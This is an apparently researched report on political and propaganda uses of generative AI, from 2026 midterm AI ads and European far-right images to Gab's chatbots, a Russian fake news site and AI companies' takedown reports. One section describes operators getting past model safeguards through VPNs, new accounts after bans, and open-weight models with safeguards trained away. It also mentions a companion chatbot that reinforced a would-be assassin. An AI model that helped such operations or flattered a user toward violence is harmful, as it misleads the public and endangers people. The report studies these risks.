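| Yoon, 2022 | No | In opposition | No | Mostly not |
| Suarez and Hutchinson, 2023 | Compared with their rivals | In the presidential race | No | No |
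| Daniels, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Palmer, 2024 | Compared with Biden | Yes | No | No |

None of these users was fringe in the sense of rejecting expert opinion, and sp.a was campaigning on the experts' side. The large parties started with video, while the long shots were early users of chatbots that could improvise. This is roughly what Horowitz's theory would predict, since a party gives up control over what an improvising chatbot says. Yoon's staff avoided the problem by writing the avatar's answers themselves. Long shots also risked little from an embarrassing reply, though Dean Phillips's supporters lost their chatbot when OpenAI suspended its developer.

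The best-known deepfake of 2024, the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, came from Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Phillips's campaign. Kramer said he had acted on his own. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million. Most campaigns were more cautious. Tuquero (2024) concluded in *'Not the AI election'* that AI did not define the 2024 campaign, even though the public had wide access to tools for making fake images, audio and video.

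### Counting the 2026 ads

By the November 2026 midterms, Republicans had largely dropped this caution. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

The multiple is large mainly because the starting figure was tiny. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 spent on AI ads in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. AI ads were still a small part of the 2026 campaign. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put total spending on campaign ads at more than $10 billion in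 late October, so $187 million is under 2% of it.

The Wesleyan researchers published three counts before the election:

| Count | AI ads found | Spending | Republican or conservative share | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | Under 30% |

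The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) counted 33 AI ads, found by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for deepfakes. The project's coders, who view ads and record what is in them, had only just begun work. By the time the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164, the coders were also flagging ads that looked AI-made for the team to check. Some of the increase could therefore come from a more thorough search. But use also grew, since 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared only in April and May.

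All three counts are too low. No federal law requires campaigns to label AI, and most of the ads the researchers found had no disclaimer. Viewers can easily notice a fake speech but not an AI-generated handshake used in place of a stock clip, and a script written by a chatbot leaves no visible trace.

The undercount could also distort the split between the parties. If Democrats used AI mostly for background footage while Republicans made deepfakes of their opponents, the researchers would have missed more of the Democratic ads. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. In the October count, about 178 ads were Republican and 42 came from everyone else. For the true numbers to be equal, the researchers would have had to miss about 136 ads from other sponsors and no Republican ones.

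Pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the AI ads and 14% of the spending in September, or roughly 18 ads and $11 million. PolitiFact reported that candidates of both parties used AI in the Texas primaries. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring.

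Established Republicans used AI as readily as their challengers did. Caldwell (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* that John Cornyn, a four-term senator from Texas, released an AI music video about the alleged corruption and infidelity of his primary opponent, Ken Paxton. Paxton, who had made his own AI ad about Cornyn, won the nomination in May.

Paxton then targeted his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, with an ad in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis, then draws in a Bible with crayons. Talarico had made many of the remarks in some form, but the ad changed some wording and dropped some context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in. Citizens for Sanity, an outside group, posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico. Outside groups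 are useful for running such ads because voters can't punish them at the polls, and candidates can say the ads weren't their idea.

### Uses that voters don't see

The gap between the parties was much smaller in everyday office work. In a March 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily, making Republicans about 1.3 times as likely to do so. In October's count of ads, Republican sponsors outnumbered all others by more than four to one.

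The survey counts any daily use by consultants, so one who has a chatbot tidy up emails counts the same as one who builds simulated voters. Axios describes Republicans doing the more ambitious work. Besides polling AI agents, they used the MiroFish platform to predict how voters would react to events such as the end of the Iran war, and the EyesOver program to follow opinion across millions of social media sites. The National Republican Senatorial Committee used AI to look for new small donors.

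Democrats also used AI tools. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reports that about 200 campaigns, from school board to federal races, used CampSight. The tool monitors what chatbots tell voters about a candidate and suggests ways to improve the answers, such as publishing full written policy proposals for the chatbots to find. Authentic, a Democratic fundraising firm, used AI to draft appeals as soon as news broke. It also tried testing its emails on simulated donors but gave up when the simulations turned into stereotypes of "coastal folks and people of color".

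The Democratic National Committee banned staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini to write code and analyze data. The committee said it chose Gemini because it worked well with the software it already had, an ordinary reason that doesn't suggest much hostility to AI. An official told Axios that staff were using AI more in 2026 than before.

Democrats were much warier of synthetic video. The National Democratic Training Committee, an independent group that trains Democratic candidates, has taught more than 1,000 people an AI course that advises against making fake videos of opponents. Talarico made the difference part of his campaign, and one of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". Meanwhile, Defend Our Courts had sent its chatbot to more than a million Wisconsin voters. Democrats and their allies were evidently willing to use AI openly and on a large scale,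 as long as they didn't use it to fake an opponent's words.

Consultants told NOTUS that AI might change campaigns most in the back office, where it makes staff more efficient. If these hidden uses matter more than ads, the Wesleyan counts greatly overstate the Republican lead in AI use as a whole, even though they are about right on video.

### Did the ads work?

Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. After "bruising" Republican losses up and down the ballot, NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the ads hadn't changed voters' minds but would probably continue. Republican strategists replied that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try.

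Before the election, many insiders had expected the opposite. Strategists and experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the ads appeared to be effective. They may have been right about the ads' effect on viewers but wrong about the election, because many other factors affected the results.

There are several other explanations in Texas alone. Paxton had been indicted for securities fraud, though not convicted, and Republican leaders in the Senate had backed Cornyn as the stronger candidate. According to Fortune (2026), Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on advertising between the May runoff and early September, while Paxton's side spent less than $3 million. Nationally, the president's approval was low and voters were worried about the cost of living, as the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) noted. Any of these could have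 lost Republicans more votes than an AI ad could win back.

The way campaigns choose where to advertise makes the comparison even less reliable. Suppose a party runs AI ads in its ten hardest races and loses six, and runs none in ten safe races and loses one. The ads would look harmful even if they had added half a point everywhere they ran. The Texas Republican primary is no more informative, because both Cornyn and Paxton used AI and one of them had to lose.

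An effect of half a point would also be normal for a political ad. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that seeing one moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average. Nobody could detect an effect that small from a state's election result. Campaigns also need to know whether an AI ad works better than a filmed ad that costs the same to show. They could test this by running one version in randomly chosen cities and the other elsewhere, then polling both sets of voters.

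The more direct evidence is limited and mixed. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads, but people can dislike an ad and still be influenced by it. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in viewers who know the scene is fake. The consultants' association's foundation polled 1,568 likely voters, and about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But in experiments, Jungherr and colleagues found that such disapproval didn't make people like the party responsible any less.

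Republicans might still benefit later. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that AI companies have gathered data during this election cycle that will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. This is a small version of the feedback loop Kokotajlo described, in which early users learn from each attempt. The data would give Republicans a lasting advantage only if the companies withheld it from Democrats and it revealed something about persuasion, rather than just about who clicks on what.

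### Europe's far right

The clearest count in Europe comes from France. AI Forensics, a non-profit group that investigates technology platforms, examined French parties' campaign material for the 2024 European and legislative elections. It found about 50 AI-generated images, none of them labeled, and all from three far-right parties: National Rally, Reconquête and The Patriots.

These parties have very different resources. National Rally came first in the European election with 31% of the vote, Reconquête won about 5%, and The Patriots are smaller still. If money or size decided which parties used AI images, President Emmanuel Macron's party should have appeared on the list before The Patriots. But the investigators could count only images they recognized as AI, so they could have missed a party that used AI more subtly.

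The Dutch Party for Freedom (PVV) is harder to classify as mainstream or fringe. Before the election of October 2025, two of its members of parliament turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing party. One image showed police taking him away. Geert Wilders, the PVV's leader, apologized. The PVV was then the largest party in parliament and had been in government until June, but it was short of money for its size, because Wilders is its only member and Dutch law gives subsidies only to parties with at least 1,000 members. The PVV lost 11 of its 37 seats, but this is little evidence of the images' effect, just as Paxton's defeat is little evidence of his ads' effect.

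Italy's League was in government when it posted AI images that showed immigrants as violent criminals. Opposition parties complained about the images to the communications regulator in April 2025. That October in Hungary, the political director of Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister for fifteen years, shared an AI video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to support cutting pensions.

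Mainstream European politicians use generative AI too, but the best-known examples are gentler. In February 2025 Macron posted deepfakes of himself in films and music videos to publicize a summit on AI. Like the BJP's clips, they used the face of someone who had consented.

Petter Törnberg and Juliana Chueri offer a possible reason for the far right's lead in *When Do Parties Lie?* (2025). They studied 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries and found that radical-right populists were much more likely than others to share links to unreliable news sites. Left-wing populists and non-populist right-wing politicians were not. They see this as a political strategy, since radical-right populists gain when people stop trusting the press and other institutions. A party with that strategy loses little when journalists expose a fake picture.

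The tweets studied date from 2017 to 2022, before most parties had image generators, so applying the result to AI is an inference. A more practical explanation is that far-right campaigns often warn about a future that nobody can photograph because it hasn't happened, such as a Europe transformed by immigration. The Republican National Committee had the same problem in 2023 when it wanted to show a second Biden term.

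### Wealth, ideology, power and risk

Having more money explains little of the Republican lead in AI advertising. In the two weeks to 11 October, pro-Republican advertisers spent $267 million on Senate races and pro-Democratic ones spent $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Republicans therefore had 58% of the spending, far below their 88% share of AI ad spending. Paxton used AI while his side was being heavily outspent, and one consultant told NOTUS that AI suits a small campaign without a $200,000 production budget. Cheap production can't fully explain the lead either, because it was also available to Democrats.

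The out-party rule doesn't fit the evidence any better. Republicans were out of the White House when they made their first AI ad in 2023 and back in it when they made most of the others. The League and Orbán's party were governing, while National Rally has never governed France. The fringe-first rule fails as well, because the Republicans of 2026 were neither short of resources nor far from power, unless "fringe" means willing to use methods that other people reject.

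Ideology is a better explanation, at least for deepfakes of opponents, but it doesn't account for the early users. A socialist party made one of the first such deepfakes, in support of climate policy. Ideology also doesn't explain why conservatives would like AI itself more. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technology, and that Republican voters are more likely to be neutral or favorable toward AI ads. But Republicans are only a little less hostile to AI. In a poll described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad.

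Of the possible explanations, risk tolerance fits the most cases. Candidates with little chance of winning risked little by letting a chatbot improvise, and the BJP and Macron kept their risk low by faking people who had agreed to it. Republicans could follow the example of the White House, which was already posting AI images of its critics. Mike Collins defended his deepfake of Jon Ossoff by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." A Democrat who did the same would have gone against the training committee's advice.

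This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a party tolerates risk is that it took one. The training course, the White House's example and the voters' attitudes are separate evidence, but they come mostly from one country and one election. The 2028 campaign will be a better test. AI video will almost certainly be cheaper by then, so if cost matters most, both parties should use more of it. If risk matters more, Republicans' use should depend on the attitudes of their voters, 63% of whom already oppose having a data center built in their area.

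## How have extremist groups, conspiracy media and covert state operations used AI?

Covert state operations now routinely use generative AI. Extremist groups have mostly experimented with it, and a few conspiracy media companies have built chatbots whose reach is unknown. These actors are fringe in different senses. Extremists are fringe in their politics and usually their budgets, conspiracy media in rejecting expert opinion, and state operations only in their methods.

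### Extremists

One of the earliest floods of AI-written posts on an extremist forum came from a non-extremist, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI. In 2022 he trained a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum popular with the far right. According to Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kilcher's bot then added tens of thousands of posts, and regular users took a long time to work out why the board was so busy.

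Most of extremists' first uses of AI date from 2023. By June, 4chan users had turned LLaMA, a Meta language model leaked earlier that year, into an antisemitic chatbot. Fake neo-Nazi images circulated on far-right Telegram channels, and al-Qaeda put out AI-made posters. Islamic State supporters used AI to transcribe and translate statements from Arabic. This may matter more than the images, because in 2014 and 2015 the group needed people fluent in each language to publish its magazines abroad.

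Many far-right groups distrusted AI. Allchorn, in *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, searched 18 public Telegram channels for posts about AI between October 2023 and February 2024. The channels belonged to groups and leaders in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Some had mentioned AI as early as 2017, but most of the posts were hostile, describing AI as part of an "anti-human agenda" and accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias. Only a handful encouraged members to use it, for example to make images or wage "information warfare". Some leaders found AI more useful as a grievance than as a tool. The British activist Tommy Robinson, for example, told followers to get their children off Snapchat because of its "non-binary AI".

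Allchorn estimated that talk about AI probably made up less than 1% or 2% of what these groups posted. Nobody has measured the share of posts in these channels that were made with AI, and it can't be inferred from how often groups discuss AI, since they can denounce it without using it or use it without saying so. The study also left out Canada because the far right there said so little about using AI, so the sample leans toward groups with some interest in it.

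Jihadists also have religious objections to some AI tools, and users of Islamist forums debate which ones are haram, or forbidden. Baele adds that a respected cleric who writes theology, or a leader who writes poetry, risks losing legitimacy if he uses AI to do it. Becker's health officers worried about their standing in their profession, and these men have a similar worry about their standing with their followers, even if they don't care what newspapers think of them.

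The evidence on recruitment is very thin. In 2023, some researchers called AI propaganda much more effective for radicalization than older kinds, but they were assessing the technology rather than counting recruits. The closest thing to a documented case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021 after intense conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, strengthened his resolve. But no extremist group had built or altered Replika, so the case shows what an overly agreeable chatbot can do and provides little evidence about recruitment by a movement.

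Baele, writing after May 2025, still described extremist uses as "sporadic and disjointed", and Allchorn's count is older. Video generators have become much cheaper and better since then, and extremists probably use them more than these sources suggest. But researchers have documented many first trials by scattered supporters, not a group that reorganized its propaganda around AI or anything comparable to the 46,000 Twitter accounts that backed the Islamic State in 2014. A movement with that many volunteers saves less by automating their work.

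### Gab and Brighteon

Conspiracy media had a clearer plan for AI. On 27 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Andrew Torba published an article called *Christians Must Enter the AI Arms Race*. Torba runs Gab, a social network with little moderation and many far-right users. He argued that existing AI systems had a liberal, globalist and "talmudic" slant, and that people who shared his beliefs had to build their own or let their enemies dominate the field. According to Skumanich and Kim's *Modes of Tracking Mal-Info in Social Media with AI/ML Tools*, by early 2024 Gab had an image generator called Gabby and a film generator called Mel, and was preparing a text generator called Based AI. In February 2024, WIRED reported that Gab's chatbots had instructions to deny the Holocaust.

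Mike Adams of Natural News announced his project eleven months after Torba's article. He releases his models under the name of his video site, Brighteon. Gab's operators could change a chatbot's opinions by writing instructions for it, whereas Adams trained Neo-LLM, released in 2024, on his own archive of articles. Training takes more work, but users can download and keep the model, and no AI company can withdraw it. His second chatbot, Enoch, followed in 2025.

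Neither project needed the money that a leading AI company spends on a new model, because people can start from a model that somebody else has trained. This weakens Williams's argument that the establishment will always have the better AI. It probably will, but a conspiracy site can use last year's version for very little money, and its readers may not notice the difference.

Unlike most start-ups, these companies also had an audience that already distrusted mainstream chatbots. Those chatbots' refusals had created demand for ones that would comply, and the Telegram groups that Allchorn studied were recommending "anti-woke" substitutes for ChatGPT to their followers.

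The size of that market is unclear. Skumanich and Kim cite a survey in which 6% of Americans got news from alternative social networks in 2022, and they expected the figure to double the next year. Gab is only one of these networks, and many of its users may never open the chatbot. Both men went beyond a first trial by releasing products and continuing to work on them, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many people use Gab's tools or Adams's, so it is unknown whether either's are widely used. Most people who find a chatbot through Gab or Natural News will already agree with the views it expresses.

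### A Russian site before and after AI

DC Weekly was part of a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site, with journalists who did not exist. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Before going public, the researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses that material for a rare comparison of the same operation before and after it adopted AI.

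Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles from outlets such as RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, changing little except the name of the source. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, such as one about the article's critical tone toward American support for the war in Ukraine. Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators were apparently using AI to choose stories as well as to write them.

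Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the operators switched to AI. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of the comparison because the operators had slowed down then, which would have made the increase look larger. Each article also covered a wider range of topics on average, with a measure of topic breadth rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

To test whether the new articles were more persuasive, the team ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-written ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the site's credibility ratings hardly changed.

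The operation produced more propaganda for its effort, and each piece was about as persuasive as before. Matching the old articles was harder than it sounds, because the site had copied them from professional writers. Copying had also limited the site to outlets that already shared its slant, whereas a model could add that slant to an ordinary news story.

The experiment used only twenty articles on one subject, and the participants had agreed to read them. The operators might also have hired people or raised their budget in September 2023, so AI may not explain all of the extra output.

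The operation relied mainly on invented stories about Ukrainian corruption, and the AI articles made DC Weekly, which published them, look like a working newspaper. One story falsely claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The most widely shared story was a carefully made fake of a kind that propagandists were producing long before they had language models.

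### Who the AI companies have caught

AI companies regularly publish reports about users they have banned. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had ten cases, including covert influence attempts that may have come from Russia and Iran. The table draws on three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. Most of the operation names are OpenAI's.

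| Operation | Reported | Likely origin | Work done with ChatGPT | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Russia | Posts and comments for the Rybar network | 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page; African news sites ran some articles |
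| Campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi | February 2026 | China | Editing of status reports | At most 108 views for a meme on the art site Pixiv |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | China | Comments and images blaming data centers for electricity prices | Little or none |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | China | Comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy | Little or none |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on each of several Telegram channels |

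The Fish Food case comes close to a controlled test of what AI contributes. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. The most popular came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Because both tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the accounts' followings probably made the difference. Rybar's main Telegram channel already had about 1.4 million subscribers, whereas an operation without such an audience can produce as many posts and have almost nobody read them.

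One way around this is to place articles in real newspapers, which already have readers. African news sites published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained scholar. Investigators found 53 articles under his name but no good evidence that he exists. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that used the same method. It involved seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

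A Russian operation in the same report depended on AI even less. It ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published work was original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents.

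Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, also lists state propaganda institutions among the users involved. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the report described nine influence cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and pushed the same political view over a week.

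The largest operation in these reports is Chinese. A user with links to law enforcement described 300 operators in one province alone, with equivalent teams elsewhere. The user's unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. That is a poor result for winning over the public, but much of the work did not need popular posts to succeed. It aimed to wear down Chinese dissidents by insulting them, impersonating them and filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended. The user claimed that some had posted less or given up.

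State operations can also reach people through general-purpose assistants. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported on 15 October 2026 that foreign governments were planning propaganda with AI, though it wasn't clear that they were using it against the midterms yet. Five days later, a Russia-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A falsehood may be more believable from an assistant than in a social media post, because people who ask an assistant about a rumor are usually looking for a reliable answer.

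Covert state operations have therefore produced AI content at scale, which neither extremist groups nor conspiracy media have clearly done. State operations were well placed to do so because they already had staff, accounts and daily quotas, and AI sped up their existing work, as Horowitz's theory would predict. Their effect on public opinion is much less certain. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but leaves open whether it changes what the public thinks.

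### Did bans and refusals slow them down?

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia or China. Operators in both countries got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and the restriction doesn't seem to have delayed them for long.

The best evidence on the effect of refusals comes from the campaign against Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT declined to help plan it in mid-October 2025. By the end of the month, the same user had returned with a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead much as first proposed. The refusal therefore delayed the operation by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

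Bans have similar limits. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a likely Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The No Bell operator used Google's Gemini for images as well as ChatGPT for text. After DC Weekly was exposed, the people behind it soon had several new sites that worked the same way.

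People can run open-weight models without going through a provider. The Chinese law enforcement user claimed that teams in the province had tried two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. People with technical skills can also train away most of a downloaded model's safeguards. Hobbyists had the antisemitic chatbot on 4chan within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

Yet commercial models must offer something that the free ones don't. The operators behind both Chinese campaigns in the June 2026 report could have used Chinese models, but they disguised their location to use ChatGPT instead. OpenAI couldn't determine why. The operators may have wanted more natural English or better images, or they may have been used to ChatGPT. If the commercial product is better, a ban harms the operation somewhat, even if it doesn't stop it.

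The choice also exposed them, as when one team uploaded a document describing its strategy for building fake accounts and avoiding detection. Investigators concluded that the team probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments.

### The operations nobody catches

The cases above include only operations that somebody detected, and AI companies can detect only those run by their own customers. Suppose 50 covert operations use commercial models and 50 run open-weight models privately. If investigators catch 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, they will publish 20 cases of commercial use and two of private use. Readers would conclude that about nine in ten operations use commercial models, when only half do.

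Careless mistakes exposed several of these operations. DC Weekly published notes that its model had written to the operators. The International Burke Institute, which claimed to be in Israel, published an article that called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles linked to the institute's supposed experts were copies of work published elsewhere. A more careful team could have avoided these mistakes, and its operation would then be missing from the record.

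But not all the known cases involve amateurs. The Chinese operation had hundreds of staff and a list of more than 100 tactics, and it came to light because one person wanted help polishing reports. A large organization has more people who can make that kind of mistake. The reports were meant for superiors, so their figures may make the unit look more impressive than it was.

The small audiences are hard to interpret too. Anthropic pointed out that an AI company can sometimes catch an operation while its operators are still building it. A campaign that loses its accounts in the first week will have few readers, which tells us little about how many it would have had by the end of the year. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picks the most notable ones and warns that they aren't typical. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to campaigns against data centers and OpenAI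 itself, subjects in which it has an obvious interest.

Some propagandists want attention from investigators. The pro-Russian Operation Overload emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to check whether they are real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Any list of known operations will therefore overrepresent groups like this one.

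Outside checks on the companies' reports have weakened. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that by August 2025, the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

Still, an operation whose fake accounts reached tens of millions of people would be hard to hide, whichever model it used, because social media companies can see the accounts. Meta tracked Doppelganger, a large Russian campaign that experimented with AI, and found that real users did little to spread its fake news sites on Meta's platforms, according to CyberScoop. Investigators are therefore more likely to have missed many small operations than an enormous one. The main exceptions would be operations that don't need fake accounts because real newspapers print their articles or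 real researchers unknowingly work for them.

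## How have health agencies, scientists and fact-checkers used AI to persuade?

Health agencies have mostly used AI in small chatbot projects, several of which never got beyond a trial. AI plays a larger role in fact-checking, where it now writes more than half of the corrections that appear on X. General-purpose assistants have a much larger audience than any health chatbot, but health agencies don't control them.

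The groups in this section are mainstream in that they accept expert opinion. Some, such as a university team that depends on a single grant, have little money or power.

### Health chatbots

A chatbot that only sent out standard information reached one of the largest audiences. In March 2020, WHO launched Health Alert on WhatsApp. People texted "hi", asked about a topic such as travel advice, and received WHO's information. The service attracted about 10 million users in four days (UN News, 2020). Andy Pattison, who managed WHO's digital projects, aimed to put the agency's material on platforms people already used (Cheney, 2020), and WhatsApp had 2 billion users.

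Bablibot, a vaccine chatbot in Pakistan, launched the same month and had 677 users after 13 months. *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot* reports that about a third of its conversations were about vaccination services and schedules, such as when a child's next injection was due. Many of these parents needed practical information more than persuasion.

Early vaccine chatbots had little ability to argue. A 2023 review, *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, found only six. A person secretly played the chatbot in two of them, and only one of the six could compose its own sentences. *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults* describes VIRA, a chatbot that Johns Hopkins University launched in 2021 with prewritten replies to 100 common concerns. Prewritten replies prevent unexpected answers, but they don't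 help much with concerns outside the list.

WHO gave up some of that control with S.A.R.A.H., which used generative AI and gave some wrong answers. It grew out of Florence, a virtual health worker from 2021 that gave basic information about COVID-19 and tobacco, according to Fortune (2024). The Star's *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers* (2024) reported that WHO hoped such technology could fill staffing gaps. WHO lists Amazon Web Services, Google and the government of Qatar among the project's supporters.

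Scientists built DebunkBot, which argues against conspiracy theories, for an experiment. It reduced participants' belief in the theories, and the scientists then made a website where anyone could try it. In American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, co-creator Thomas Costello estimates that 65,000 people had tried it. He says a New York Times story sent the site a lot of traffic, so many visitors were probably curious readers rather than committed believers. Some teachers have since used it in class, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

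The researchers have also suggested putting a version of the bot on Reddit, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*. That could reach believers who would never visit a debunking site, but it would mean approaching people who hadn't asked for a debate, and some would resent it.

### Chatbots compared with leaflets

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot would do better than a health agency's leaflet that was already good. The study included 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. The HPV vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers that the virus causes. None of the parents knew of their child having had the vaccine, and on average they rated their likelihood of getting it for the child within a year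 at 27 out of 100.

The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. They gave GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating in two of the groups, and those parents then talked with it for at least three minutes. It replied to one group in its usual style and to the other in no more than three sentences at a time. A third group spent at least three minutes reading official material from their own country, and the fourth got no message. The table gives the effect on parents' intentions compared with no message, as a fraction of the typical spread in their answers.

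| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear effect |

The chatbots therefore had no advantage over the existing material, which had the only effect that lasted 45 days. None of the three led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated, though 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment.

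More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 (11%) began the session but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 (3%) in the leaflet group. Some may have found the chatbot tiresome, which would matter more outside a paid study. On the other hand, GPT-4o is now an old model, and the team hadn't trained it to persuade.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports an American trial in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV more than a government brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that the researchers measured intentions in the same session, and that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure. The extra time might explain the difference.

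The best evidence that a vaccine chatbot can change behavior comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes to two weeks' access to a chatbot or to the usual local promotion. Among 2,671 parents of girls, 7.1% of those with the chatbot had their daughter vaccinated against HPV or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these parents had only booked. When the trial ended, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had been vaccinated.

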